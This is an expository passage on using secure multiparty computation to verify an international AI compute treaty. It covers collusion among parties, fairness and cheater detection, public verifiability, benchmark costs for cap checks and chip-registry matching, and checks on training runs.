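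### Blocs and neutrals

A threshold treats every group of the same size as equally likely to conspire, but allies that already share intelligence are more likely to pool their shares than rivals are. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer therefore replaced the threshold with a list of all the coalitions that might form. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, they showed that if colluding parties only leak information, a protocol can compute any function with perfect secrecy exactly when no two coalitions on the list together include every party. If colluding parties may also lie, the same result holds exactly when no three coalitions together include every party.

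The two-coalition rule is necessary because two coalitions that cover everyone are in effect two parties, and two parties can't achieve this kind of security, as explained above.

Suppose there are five computing parties, made up of the allies A1 and A2, their rivals B1 and B2, and one neutral, N. If each bloc acts as one and N joins neither, the possible coalitions are A1 with A2, B1 with B2, and N alone. The two blocs together leave out N, and either bloc together with N leaves out the other bloc, so the condition holds. Ordinary secret sharing in which any three of the five shares restore the secret is enough.

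Now suppose N might secretly join A's bloc. The coalition of A1, A2 and N and the coalition of B1 and B2 together include all five parties, so the condition fails. Under the ordinary scheme, A's bloc would hold three shares and could read all of B's figures. Requiring four shares instead of three would protect the stored figures, but the shares would then lie on curves of degree three. The product of two such curves takes seven points to determine, and there are only five parties. The theorem rules out every other scheme as well. Adding the allies A3 and B3 doesn't help, because A's bloc plus N and B's bloc still include every party.

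Suppose instead that either bloc might win over one neutral, and nobody knows which. Two neutrals are too few, because one coalition could be A1, A2 and N1 and the other B1, B2 and N2, which together include all six parties. With three neutrals, two such coalitions can include at most two of them, so at least one neutral is always left out of both. The treaty would then have seven computing parties, and any four shares would restore a secret. If each bloc might win over two neutrals, the treaty would need five. In general, it needs one more neutral than the two blocs could win over in total.

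Two neutrals would be enough if A's bloc could win one over but B's could not. That arrangement is acceptable under the list, although it would fail a simple head count because A1, A2 and a neutral are three of the six parties. But the list has to contain every coalition that any member fears. If each bloc nominates a neutral, A will suspect B's nominee of siding with B, and B will suspect A's nominee of siding with A. Those two feared coalitions together include all six parties, so the blocs need a third neutral whom neither side suspects, or at least whom neither side expects to defect to the other bloc along with that bloc's nominee.

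Protocols for such lists can work by "player simulation", an idea named in the title of Hirt and Maurer's paper. The parties start from the three-party protocol with A, B and N, where A and B now stand for whole blocs. They then replace N with a committee of N1, N2 and N3, who hold N's numbers only as shares and carry out each of N's steps as a small joint computation of their own. If A's bloc wins over N1, it gets only a share of N's share, which reveals nothing. It would need to win over two of the three members to control N.

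The treaty needs more neutrals if parties may lie. In the five-party example, the two blocs and N are three coalitions that together include everyone, so no error-free protocol exists. If either bloc might win over one neutral, three coalitions could include three neutrals, and the treaty would need a fourth. Here too, allowing broadcast and a tiny chance of error lowers the requirement. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* shows that the two-coalition condition is then sufficient even against liars. The treaty would then need one neutral if neither bloc can win any over, and three if either might win over one.

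Cramer and colleagues give an example with two mutually suspicious blocs and no neutrals. With twenty members in each bloc, they would allow for up to 18 cheats from one bloc, or up to three if the cheats come from both. No three of these coalitions together include all forty parties, so a protocol exists. A limit based only on the number of cheats would be 13. The example exceeds that limit by assuming that at least two members of each bloc always stay honest. An alliance of loosely connected democracies might meet that condition. If one government directs the whole bloc, its twenty members count as a single party, and the treaty again needs neutrals or must rely on computationally hard problems.

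### Collusion that leaves no trace

No proof can establish that the list is right, and experience won't reveal a mistake either. An inspector who opens a sealed container breaks the seal. But if an official at N read the number 41 to B over the telephone, B would have A's figure and A would have no evidence of the leak, because the protocol would run as before and the verdict would be correct. Tags and cross-checks can expose false messages, but not this kind of disclosure.

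The danger also lasts as long as states keep their shares. If B and N both keep theirs from 2027, they can pool them in 2045 under governments that nobody considered when drawing up the list.

A party can be corrupted by a break-in as well as by bribery or persuasion. Cramer and colleagues define passive corruption as an attacker obtaining everything a party knows while the party keeps following the protocol correctly. So if B breaks into N's server, N is corrupt in the theorem's sense, even if its staff are honest. In the seven-party arrangement, B's bloc needs to break into only two of the three neutrals, and if all three run the same software, one flaw could be enough. Real systems have failed this way even though the parties holding the keys looked independent. The 1988 guarantees still hold against an attacker who picks targets one at a time while the protocol is running, as long as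 the total never exceeds what the protocol allows.

An attacker may also read one party's secrets while sending false messages through another. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer) models this case with a list of pairs, each naming the parties that lie and the parties that only leak. A treaty could use such a list to specify that B's bloc might cheat while N, at worst, has a spy on its staff.

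The parties can refresh their shares using Shamir's trick of adding a random line through the origin. This makes theft over a long period harder, because old shares can't be combined with new ones. The threshold then applies to the number of parties an attacker breaks into between one refresh and the next, rather than over the life of the treaty.

The parties have to delete their old shares. If B left its old 68 on a backup disk, a spy who had copied N's old 24 could combine the two and get the total of 55. A can't confirm that B deleted anything, so refreshing protects against outside thieves much better than against a member that keeps its files. It doesn't help if B and N conspire, because they can pool their current shares. Refreshing also gives a malicious party a new way to change the total. If N contributes a line that passes through 3 instead of zero, the hidden total rises to 58,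 so the parties need to verify the refreshing lines as they verified the original shares.

Traceable secret sharing is meant to make pooling risky. A deals the shares, but each one includes something A does not know. If N sells its share and A gets access to the buyer or the buyer's equipment, A can extract evidence that the share came from N. A could not have made up that evidence, so a court or treaty body has reason to believe it. But B's intelligence service is unlikely to let A examine its computers, so a direct deal between B and N would probably stay hidden. The method is more useful against an official at N who is thinking of selling to a stranger, since the stranger could be working for A.

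## Theory: what happens when a party walks out or cheats

Suppose A and B use a garbled circuit, with no third party, to check whether they are within their combined cap. B works through the tables, reads the verdict off the last wire and then has to send it to A. If the verdict is "over the cap", B can instead cut the connection and blame a power failure, leaving B as the only one who knows the verdict.

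Cryptographers call a protocol fair if no party can get the result while keeping it from the others. Three parties can achieve this as long as only one of them misbehaves. If A, B and N hold the verdict as points on a line, any two points are enough to recover it, so B and N can finish without A. With only two parties, the one due to send the last message can keep the verdict from the other by withholding that message.

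### The limit for two parties

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no rearrangement of the messages can fix this in general. The proof uses a simple task where two parties exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every stage, each party needs a fallback, the bit it will use if the other goes silent. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and must match after the last message. So at some point one party's fallback must be a better predictor of the outcome than the other's.

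Suppose A is ahead at round 6 and wants a 0. If its fallback is 0, A sends one more message, which makes B's fallback more likely to be 0, and then quits. If its fallback is 1, A quits at once and leaves B with an older fallback that is less likely to match the 1. In a protocol of r rounds whose honest parties always agree, at least one strategy of this kind shifts the other party's odds by at least 1/(8r + 2), which is 1 in 82 for 10 rounds. More rounds can make the shift smaller but never remove it. Better encryption doesn't help, because the party that quits follows the protocol until it leaves. The proof also covers larger groups in which half the parties collude, since each half can act as one of the two parties.

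This limit applies to some treaty questions. Suppose a parity clause requires A and B to use equal amounts of compute, and each has used either 20 or 40 units. If they could compare the two figures fairly, they could also toss a fair coin by each entering 20 or 40 at random and treating "equal" as heads and "unequal" as tails. Cleve ruled out such a toss.

### Why a cap is an exception

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can fairly compute "greater than", provided the inputs come from a short list of values. For two decades before that, most cryptographers had believed that two parties could compute nothing of interest fairly. Checking a total against a cap is a comparison of this type, because a + b exceeds 60 exactly when a is greater than 60 − b, and B can do that subtraction alone. With the usual figures, A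 enters 20 and B enters 60 − 35 = 25. Since 20 is not greater than 25, the verdict is "within".

A and B first run an ordinary, unfair protocol that gives each of them half of every entry in two hidden lists. A's list has the verdict at position 20 and blanks everywhere else, and B's list has it at position 25. One half of an entry reveals nothing on its own. The two states then go through the positions in order. At each position, B sends its half of the entry in A's list, and A replies with its half of the entry in B's list. A therefore learns the verdict at position 20, and B learns it at position 25.

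If A quits at position 22, after seeing the verdict, B assumes that A's figure was 22, adds its own 35 to get 57, and correctly concludes "within". This always works. If B has not yet reached its own entry, the current position plus B's figure can't exceed the cap. A's real figure is no higher than the current position, so the real total can't exceed the cap either.

After a breach, B learns first. If A had used 30, the total would be 65, and B would see "over" at position 25. If B then quits before sending its half for position 27, A assumes that B entered 26, which corresponds to a figure of 34. A then gets a total of 64 and also concludes "over".

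The protocol needs one exchange for every possible value. If the states report their figures in 1,000 steps, they need about 1,000 exchanges of two messages each, plus the preparation. At a tenth of a second per message, the exchanges take about 200 seconds. With 64-bit figures they would take longer than the age of the universe, so the figures have to be coarse. With 1,000 steps on a scale from 0 to 50 units, each step would be 0.05 units, and rounding by both states could hide an excess of at most 0.1 units.

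A can still quit before it has learned anything. If it leaves at position 1, B assumes a figure of 1 and concludes "within", even if A used 50. The definition of fairness permits this because A could have entered a false 1 from the start. But a treaty that makes A commit to its figure in advance prevents that false entry, so it should treat walking out as an offence in itself, whatever B concludes.

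*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) later identified the yes-or-no questions that two parties can settle fairly. Weaker guarantees are available for the rest. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) showed that partial fairness is possible whenever the number of possible answers is small, as it is for a one-bit verdict. An older technique, gradual release, lets both parties recover the result with similar amounts of computing if either one stops. It suits an AI treaty badly, because a state with ten times as many chips would finish the same work ten times sooner. Admitting a neutral third party would be simpler, if the states can find one.

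### Catching a false message

A party can also stay to the end and send wrong numbers. In the version of tagging described earlier, each party's share had its own tag. The SPDZ protocol, from Damgård, Pastro and colleagues' *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, instead puts a single tag on the secret. The tag is the secret times a key that nobody knows. Each party holds a random share of the secret, the key and the tag, and the shares of each value add up to that value.

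Suppose the total is 55 and the key is 17. The tag is 55 × 17 = 935, or 26 modulo 101.

| Party | Piece of the total | Piece of the key | Piece of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| N | 23 | 3 | 17 |

Now N announces 24 instead of 23, so the total appears to be 56. To check it, each party multiplies 56 by its piece of the key and subtracts the product from its piece of the tag. A gets 63, B gets 71 and N gets 51, which add up to 84 modulo 101. The sum would have been 0 for the true total of 55. N could have made it 0 by adding the key, 17, to its result, but N doesn't know the key. Its chance of guessing the key is as small as with separate tags.

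The parties must commit to their three results before anyone reveals one. Otherwise N could wait for the 63 and the 71 and then announce 68, which brings the sum to zero. To save time, SPDZ delays all the checks until just before the end, when the parties test a random combination of every number they have opened and open the verdict only if the test succeeds. This protects an honest party even if all the others are corrupt.

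### Finding out who did it

When a check fails in SPDZ, the honest parties know that somebody lied but can't tell who. Cryptographers call this plain abort. Spini and Fehr (2016), in *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation*, consider it a serious obstacle to practical use, since a party that expects to dislike the result can make the computation fail without any risk. That party may even learn the result while the others don't. If A, B and N ran a treaty check this way, a state over its cap could make every run fail without being identified.

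Identifiable abort means that the computation may still fail, but the honest parties learn the name of at least one cheater. Two parties need no extra mechanism for this, because an honest B knows that the culprit must be A, although C, watching from outside, can't tell which of them cheated. With more parties, identifying a cheater is harder. In SPDZ one party collects the others' pieces, adds them up and announces the sum. If A does this job and accuses N of sending a bad piece, N can reply that A altered it, and B can't tell which of them is lying. Spini and Fehr split the computation into blocks. After a dispute, the parties list both A and N as suspects and repeat the block with somebody else collecting the pieces. This makes the computation take at most twice as long, unless a party cheats so openly that the others have to check its encrypted commitments to find the bad piece.

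They note that the parties could avoid such disputes by broadcasting every piece from the start, but reject this because large computations would require too much communication. It is probably practical for a compute cap, since the comparison takes a few thousand multiplications and three states could easily publish every signed message in a common log.

Guaranteed output is stronger still, because the honest parties get the verdict whatever the cheaters do. It generally requires an honest majority. The difference is especially important for a treaty, because the cheater is often the state under examination. If A's figure exists only in pieces that add up to it, as in SPDZ, A takes its piece when it leaves, and the others can identify A but can't determine whether it exceeded the cap. If the figure is instead shared as points on a line, B and N can finish the computation without A and get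 the verdict, but they could also conspire to read the figure.

After an identifiable abort, the honest parties can expel the cheater and start again. Spini and Fehr warn that the cheater's undiscovered allies, having seen the result of the failed run, could enter different figures in the next one. The parties can prevent this by committing to their figures before the first run and checking those commitments in every later one.

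### Cheating as a calculated risk

Protecting against every false message takes more computation and communication than protecting against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn others' data from the messages they receive. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate level of protection for parties that would cheat only if they could avoid being caught, which they think describes many political and diplomatic settings. Their protocols guarantee only a fixed chance of catching each attempt to cheat.

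To apply this to a garbled circuit, B asks A for ten versions of the same circuit, chooses nine at random for A to open, and uses the tenth. If A has rigged one of them, B misses it only if it is the one left unopened. A can also cheat by supplying a useless string for the value 1 of one of B's digits. The computation then breaks down only if that digit is 1, so B's complaint would reveal the digit. B can counter this by splitting each digit into several random pieces. Aumann and Lindell calculate that B catches half of all attempts to cheat with three circuits and three pieces per digit, and about 90% with ten of each.

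Even when B catches A cheating, B may struggle to convince anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi point out in *Calling out Cheaters* that B could have invented the whole exchange to frame A. Having A sign every message doesn't fully solve this. A could refuse to continue on seeing that B was about to check the rigged circuit, and B might have to reveal its own secret figure to prove its case. Their protocol uses a form of oblivious transfer in which B receives the material for its checks together with A's signature, and A never learns which circuits B chose to check. If B finds a fault, it can publish a certificate that anyone can verify. The certificate reveals nothing about B's figure, and B can't produce one against a party that followed the rules. Cryptographers call this publicly verifiable covert security.

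Asharov and Orlandi also show how likely detection must be for a treaty to deter cheating. Suppose A would gain 10 points by cheating successfully and lose 30 if the world found out. At a detection probability of one half, cheating is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points on average, so A should stay honest. If only B would find out, A might lose just 5 points, and cheating would be worth 2.5 points on average. In general, for a gain G and a penalty P, the detection probability must exceed G/(G + P). If B checks all circuits but one, there must be more than 1 + G/P circuits.

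| Gain | Penalty | Detection probability must exceed | Circuits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97.1% | 35 |
| 10 | 0 | no probability is enough | – |

A zero penalty is plausible for a state that already plans to leave the treaty, since it has little to lose by cheating before it goes. For other states, the cumulative risk of detection grows with each attempt. A state that cheats in ten yearly checks, each with a detection probability of one half, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection every time. MIRI's system overview points out that attackers can rehearse on replicas of the equipment. Rehearsing might help them exploit a flaw in B's software, but it can't help them guess B's random choice of circuits.

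According to Liu, Lai and colleagues in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, catching half of all cheating attempts takes 20–40% more work than a protocol for semi-honest parties, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies the work by ten. An undetected cheater may learn the other state's whole figure and choose the verdict. Liu and colleagues reduce that damage by having both states garble circuits and comparing the two results. The cheater then learns at most one extra bit and can't change the verdict. At a detection rate of 90%, this adds about 10% more work.

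A single comparison with a cap takes little computation even with 35 circuits, so the states might as well use full protection. Covert security is more attractive for computations too large for full protection, such as testing a model.

### Convincing a state that took no part

Suppose A, B and N announce "within the cap", and C wants to know whether to believe them. A has good reason to trust the result because it chose its own random numbers and checked the tags, but C did neither. Even if the three showed C all their messages, they could have made up the record together. A threshold signature wouldn't prove the verdict true either, because the signers could sign a false one.

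*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) aims to let anyone check the result, even if every computing party is corrupt. The parties publish a commitment to each secret number, and outsiders can add these commitments together. From the commitments to 20 and 35, C can make a commitment to 55 without learning any of the three numbers. Beaver's triples reduce multiplication to sums of hidden numbers and openly announced differences, so C can repeat the whole calculation on commitments and check that the announced verdict matches. This protects only the verdict's correctness, since three corrupt parties could still read everyone's figures.

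C could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof. The prover usually needs to know all the secrets, but here no single party knows both A's figure and B's. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) shows how several parties can produce a proof jointly, each using only its shares of the secrets. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof, so C would check one small file instead of a long record of messages. Checking usually takes far less work than repeating the computation (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

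The proof has to refer to the right figures, because A and B could otherwise produce a valid proof about two harmless numbers. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) combines joint proofs with commitments, so that a proof in December could cover the same figures that A and B committed to in January. It would not show that those figures were true in January.

Since A has to help make the proof, it can refuse. C should therefore treat a missing proof on the reporting date as a failed check. Protocols that assume a majority of parties are honest can remove that veto. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) aims for a protocol in which anyone can verify the result and identify cheaters, and no malicious party can block the outcome.

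### Telling a fault from sabotage

A certificate proves that A's machine signed a wrong message, but not that A meant to cheat. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the machine's memory just before A signs, the certificate against A will still be valid. Naci Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's overview, calls this the attribution problem. Cheating becomes less risky if states can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the treaty if they treat every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

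The overview distinguishes failures by how much they prove. If a prover can't produce data that matches its earlier commitment, it has failed the check outright. If a recomputation gives a different result, the prover may have lied or the equipment may have broken down, so the parties have to investigate. If the checking devices disagree, they release nothing, and the parties investigate the disagreement. The same distinctions apply to MPC. A state that can't open its own commitment has no good excuse, but a failed tag check doesn't show who is at fault.

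Investigators can do more if the failure happened during preparation. The triples and masks don't depend on anybody's secret figures, so the parties can discard the batch and publish the random numbers behind it. Anyone can then recompute every message and find the machine that went wrong. Once the real figures have entered the computation, publishing the random numbers would expose them. Each state can also run its part on two separate machines and compare the results before signing. This makes accidental errors rare, and a state that refuses to do it has a weaker excuse if it sends a wrong message.

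Deliberate faults can also leak secrets, as with the useless string that breaks the computation only if B's digit is 1. Each such fault can reveal one bit, so the overview suggests that the prover and verifier agree on a maximum number of faults, beyond which they assume something is wrong.

Suppose A and B run a check every month and honest equipment fails in 1% of runs. If failures are independent, three or more in a year would happen by accident about once in 5,000 years. A limit of two failures a year would therefore almost never put an honest state under suspicion. A saboteur who caused two failures would learn two bits, enough to narrow B's figure to about a quarter of its range. But failures may not be independent. A bad software update, for example, could make all twelve checks fail, so the parties should keep the old version and repeat a failed run on it, with the same committed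 figures, before they accuse anyone.

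## Benchmarks: the cost of checking compute totals and chip registries

A compute-cap check is a long addition followed by a comparison with the cap. Researchers have measured both operations, usually as parts of larger jobs such as database queries, and their results suggest that a verdict would take a few seconds. Matching lists of ten million chips takes from a few seconds to about half an hour, depending on how much the parties are willing to reveal and how fast their network links are.

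### A thousand data centres and three continents

Suppose 1,000 data centres each report a year's compute as a 64-bit number, and A, B and N run the computation from three different continents. Each data centre splits its number and sends one 8-byte share to each computing party, so each party receives 8 kilobytes in total. It adds up its 1,000 shares in a few microseconds and sends nothing to the other two.

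The computing parties exchange no messages until they compare the total with the cap. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025) describes a comparison circuit that takes three rounds for 4-bit numbers and one more each time the length doubles, so 64-bit numbers take seven. Converting the total into hidden bits beforehand takes about seven more. Nishide and Ohta's older method takes 13 rounds, and the 2026 protocol by Wang and colleagues takes two after heavy preparation. Ten rounds is a reasonable middle value.

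Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message between Washington and Beijing, some 11,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 55 milliseconds. Allowing 0.2 seconds per round leaves a wide margin for cable detours and router delays. At that rate, ten rounds take 2 seconds.

The parties exchange so little data that the amount hardly matters. In the three-party protocol that Baum and Buxbaum use, each party sends 8 bytes in each of the seven rounds of a 64-bit comparison, or 56 bytes in total, plus somewhat more for the conversion.

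The parties also have to check that each report lies in a sensible range, which adds 1,000 comparisons. These are independent, so the parties can batch them into the same messages, and the number of rounds barely changes. The closest task Baum and Buxbaum measured is a standard database query that filters sales records by date, discount and quantity, then adds up the revenue from those that match. With three semi-honest parties, each party sent about 0.3 kilobytes per record. At that rate, each party would send about 300 kilobytes for a thousand reports, which is less than a typical photograph.

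### What distance does to the running time

Baum and Buxbaum ran 31 queries on rented Amazon servers, first over a local network with a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds and then with a round trip of 20 milliseconds. The second round trip was almost 70 times as long, but the queries took only 1.2 to 6.9 times as long, because in a query on millions of records the machines have data to process and send while they wait for replies. When they spread the servers over four American regions, with round trips of up to 61 milliseconds, running times rose by at most a further factor of 1.7 for three semi-honest parties and 1.9 for four parties with malicious security.

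A single comparison has no other computation to run while messages travel, so its running time grows in proportion to the network delay. The ten rounds that take 2 seconds between continents would take about 3 milliseconds in one building. Distance therefore slows a cap check by a far larger factor than it slows any of those queries, but the check still finishes in seconds.

Distance can also change which protocol is fastest. *BlindStep* (2026), which tests ways for several parties to reason jointly over private data, found that the fastest variant on a local network was slower over long distances than one with fewer rounds. The survey *SoK* found a similar reversal when it varied bandwidth instead of delay. It compared 1,024 pairs of numbers under about two dozen protocols, usually with three machines on a single switch. Garbled circuits were the fastest of the semi-honest protocols that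 tolerate one corrupt party, but they sent 128 bits for every bit of the calculation. On low-bandwidth links, a protocol with full malicious security was faster. The 128-fold expansion is harmless for a single verdict, so garbled circuits suit two distant states better than the bandwidth results suggest.

The parties can also arrange the work around the slowest network connection. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, 2022) describes a semi-honest three-party protocol in which one party does its share of the multiplications in advance, and only the other two exchange messages round by round. N could take the advance role from a remote location without delaying the verdict.

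Adding computing parties slows the computation. *SoK* therefore advises using the smallest group that meets the security requirements, and notes that the most widely used software is mature mainly for two or three parties. If two blocs might each win over one neutral party, the computation needs seven parties. The extra time would hardly matter for one comparison, but the treaty would depend on software that has been used much less.

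### The price of stopping liars

In Baum and Buxbaum's filter-and-add query, moving from three semi-honest parties to four parties with malicious security doubled the data per record and party from 0.3 to 0.6 kilobytes. Malicious security can also double the number of rounds. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) measured this on BERT-Base, a small language model, where the extra rounds took up 39 of the 89.7 seconds of a run over a long-distance network. For the cap check, doubling the rounds would mean waiting 4 seconds instead of 2, so A, B and N would save almost nothing by settling for semi-honest security.

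It is harder to be sure that the protection works. Fantastic Four, the four-party protocol in Baum and Buxbaum's tests, saves time by letting the parties keep computing and compare hashes of their messages later, in batches. In 2026, Brüggemann and Schneider showed in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* that a cheater could plant an error that made the later hashes reveal the share the cheater was missing. The cheater could then recover secrets just before the honest parties stopped. MP-SPDZ, the general-purpose library that *SoK* used for its measurements, had the same flaw.

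Baum and Buxbaum report that their first repair made sorting three to six times slower on smaller inputs but less than 1% slower on 268 million rows, so the repair is practical. Years of speed tests could not have exposed the flaw, because every machine in them followed the protocol.

### Matching sold chips with installed chips

Several proposals for international agreements include chip registries, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One check would compare the serial numbers of the chips that a seller shipped to A with those that A's operator lists in its declared data centres. Chips that appear only on the seller's list may be running somewhere undeclared. The seller doesn't want to reveal its other customers, and the operator doesn't want to reveal what it bought elsewhere.

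Serial numbers follow patterns, so if the two sides exchanged hashes of them, either could recover the other's numbers by hashing every plausible one and looking for matches. Private set intersection, a method for finding the items two lists have in common, replaces the hashes with codes that depend on a secret key. In the version below, the seller holds the key and all arithmetic is modulo 23.

Both sides first convert serial numbers into ordinary numbers by a public rule. Suppose a chip on both lists becomes 4, and the seller's key is 5. The chip's code is 4⁵, which is 12 modulo 23. The operator obtains it like this:

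1. The operator picks a random exponent, here 3, and sends 4³, which is 18. The seller can't tell which chip this is, because another chip with another exponent could also have given 18.
2. The seller raises 18 to the power of its key and returns the result, 3.
3. The operator raises 3 to the fourth power and gets 12. This cancels its own exponent, because 3 × 4 = 12 and the twelfth power of any number used here is the number itself.
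4. The seller calculates the codes of all the chips on its own list, shuffles them and sends them over. If it also sold a chip that becomes 9, the operator receives 12 and 8 in random order. It recognises the 12 and can't tell which chip the 8 stands for.

Real versions use far larger numbers. Cryptographers call steps 1 to 3 an oblivious pseudorandom function, and the fastest protocols compute one with arithmetic that takes less computation than raising numbers to powers. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) matched two lists of about a million items in 0.37 seconds between semi-honest parties, sending 187 bits per item. An earlier malicious-secure protocol, from Rindal and Schoppmann's *VOLE-PSI*, took 6.2 seconds and just under 59 megabytes for lists of that length. Time and data both grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, so ten million chips would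 take about 4 seconds and 234 megabytes with the first protocol, or about a minute and 560 megabytes with the second.

*Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI* later found a flaw in the security proof behind such protocols. A cheating party can obtain codes for more items than the proof allows. In the registry check, an operator could use this to test serial numbers it doesn't have and learn which chips the seller shipped to others.

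The bigger difficulty is controlling who learns the matches. In the steps above, only the operator learns them, and B has no reason to believe the operator's account. If the two swap roles, the seller learns exactly which chips are missing from the declared data centres, which is much more than a verdict. The treaty might only need to establish that fewer than 50,000 of the ten million chips are missing. A protocol can check this without revealing the matches, but it sends much more data. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2024) measured 100 to 1,000 times the traffic of a method that reveals them, with semi-honest parties on a local network.

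Three or four computing parties can get the same one-bit answer by sorting. They receive both lists as shares, combine them into 20 million rows and sort the rows without seeing their contents. A serial number on both lists then appears in two neighbouring rows, so the parties compare each row with the next, count the matches and compare the total with the limit. Sorting takes most of the effort. Baum and Buxbaum's three semi-honest parties exchanged 196 gigabytes to sort 16.8 million rows. In other runs, three semi-honest parties sorted 537 million rows in just over 70 minutes, and four parties with malicious security sorted 134 million in about 35 minutes. The table shows these sorting results and the set-intersection results scaled to ten million chips on each list.

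| Method | Parties | Security | What comes out | Data sent in total | Time on fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set intersection | 2 | Semi-honest | Matching serial numbers | 0.23 GB | 4 seconds |
| Set intersection | 2 | Malicious | Matching serial numbers | 0.56 GB | 1 minute |
| Sorting | 3 | Semi-honest, one corrupt party | Verdict only | 230 GB | 3 minutes |
| Sorting | 4 | Malicious, one corrupt party | Verdict only | 790 GB | 5 minutes |

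The sorting times were measured on a local network running at 25 gigabits per second. If each party could send only 1 gigabit per second, transmission alone would take about 10 minutes with three parties and 26 minutes with four. Because the check happens only once or twice a year, that delay is acceptable in exchange for hiding which chips are missing.

A large seller would have to match its list with those of many operators. Sun, Katz and colleagues designed a malicious-secure protocol for this situation in *Large-Scale Private Set Intersection in the Client-Server Setting*. The seller publishes an encoded version of its whole list once, and each operator then checks its own short list against it.

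Several sellers could also merge their lists into one registry without revealing who sold which chip. In *Breaking Free* (2024), three semi-honest parties with about a million items each computed such a union in 4.4 seconds on a local network and 33.1 seconds on a simulated long-distance one, not counting preparation. The protocol was 5.8 times as fast as its predecessor locally but only 1.6 times as fast over the long-distance network, so a treaty body that chose software by its local speed would gain less than it expected between distant sites. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) shows the same pattern for intersections among several parties, with a speed-up over earlier work of 2.5 to 8.3 times on a local network and 1.7 to 3.4 times with an 80-millisecond round trip.

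### What these tests leave out

Papers in this literature use "wide-area network" loosely. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) applies the term to a round trip of 2 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel through about 200 kilometres of cable and back. Researchers also tend to run the machines in one place and simulate a constant delay between them. On a real link between rival states, every round has to wait for the slowest message, and a broken cable stops the run.

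In a typical benchmark, one team writes the software, installs it on every machine and restarts it when something goes wrong. When Baum and Buxbaum ran MP-SPDZ for comparison, for example, it crashed or ran out of memory on the larger sorts. In a treaty check, A and B would each have to inspect the code, compile it independently and agree on every update, and a crash could look like sabotage. That work could easily take months, so the 2 seconds of computation are a poor guide to the time and effort the first verdict would take.

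The test data is also invented, so nobody has a motive to lie about it, as an operator might about real totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. If a data centre reports half of what it used, the three parties will run the computation correctly but base their verdict on a false total. The registry check is somewhat harder to cheat, because the seller keeps its own record of each sale and the operator can't erase it. But the operator can still list the serial number of a chip that it has moved to a secret site, and the two lists will match.

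## Benchmarks: the cost of checking training runs and models

A verifier has to examine the training itself to catch a data centre that under-reports its compute. Accurate totals might not be enough either. MIRI's system overview argues that they reveal little about whether a state obeys rules on how it builds and uses its models. Addressing either problem means running parts of a neural network inside the joint computation. Even a small check of this kind sends about a million times as much data as the cap check on 1,000 data centres.

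### Recomputing parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, in small steps, each based on a batch of data. While A trains, it keeps a transcript: the settings, the random seed, the data in the order it used them, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. It gives B only hashes of these. The check has four steps:

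1. At random moments, firmware on each of A's chips copies the piece of the model in that chip's memory and stores a hash of it.
2. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips, and A has to show which transcript each hash belongs to.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the first of each pair, repeats the training steps in between and compares the outcome with the second.
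4. If these segments hold up, the verifier can use the transcript to work out how much compute the run took, what data went into it and how the model scores on agreed tests.

If a transcript has 1,000 segments, repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original compute. Shavit estimated that with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. This would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

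A could try to invent a transcript in which more innocent-looking training produces the right weights. For example, it might present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. A could also be required to commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what the weights will be or when a chip will record them. Committing to data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. Nobody had a provably secure method when Shavit wrote, and researchers had already fooled the heuristic checks of an earlier scheme, proof of learning.

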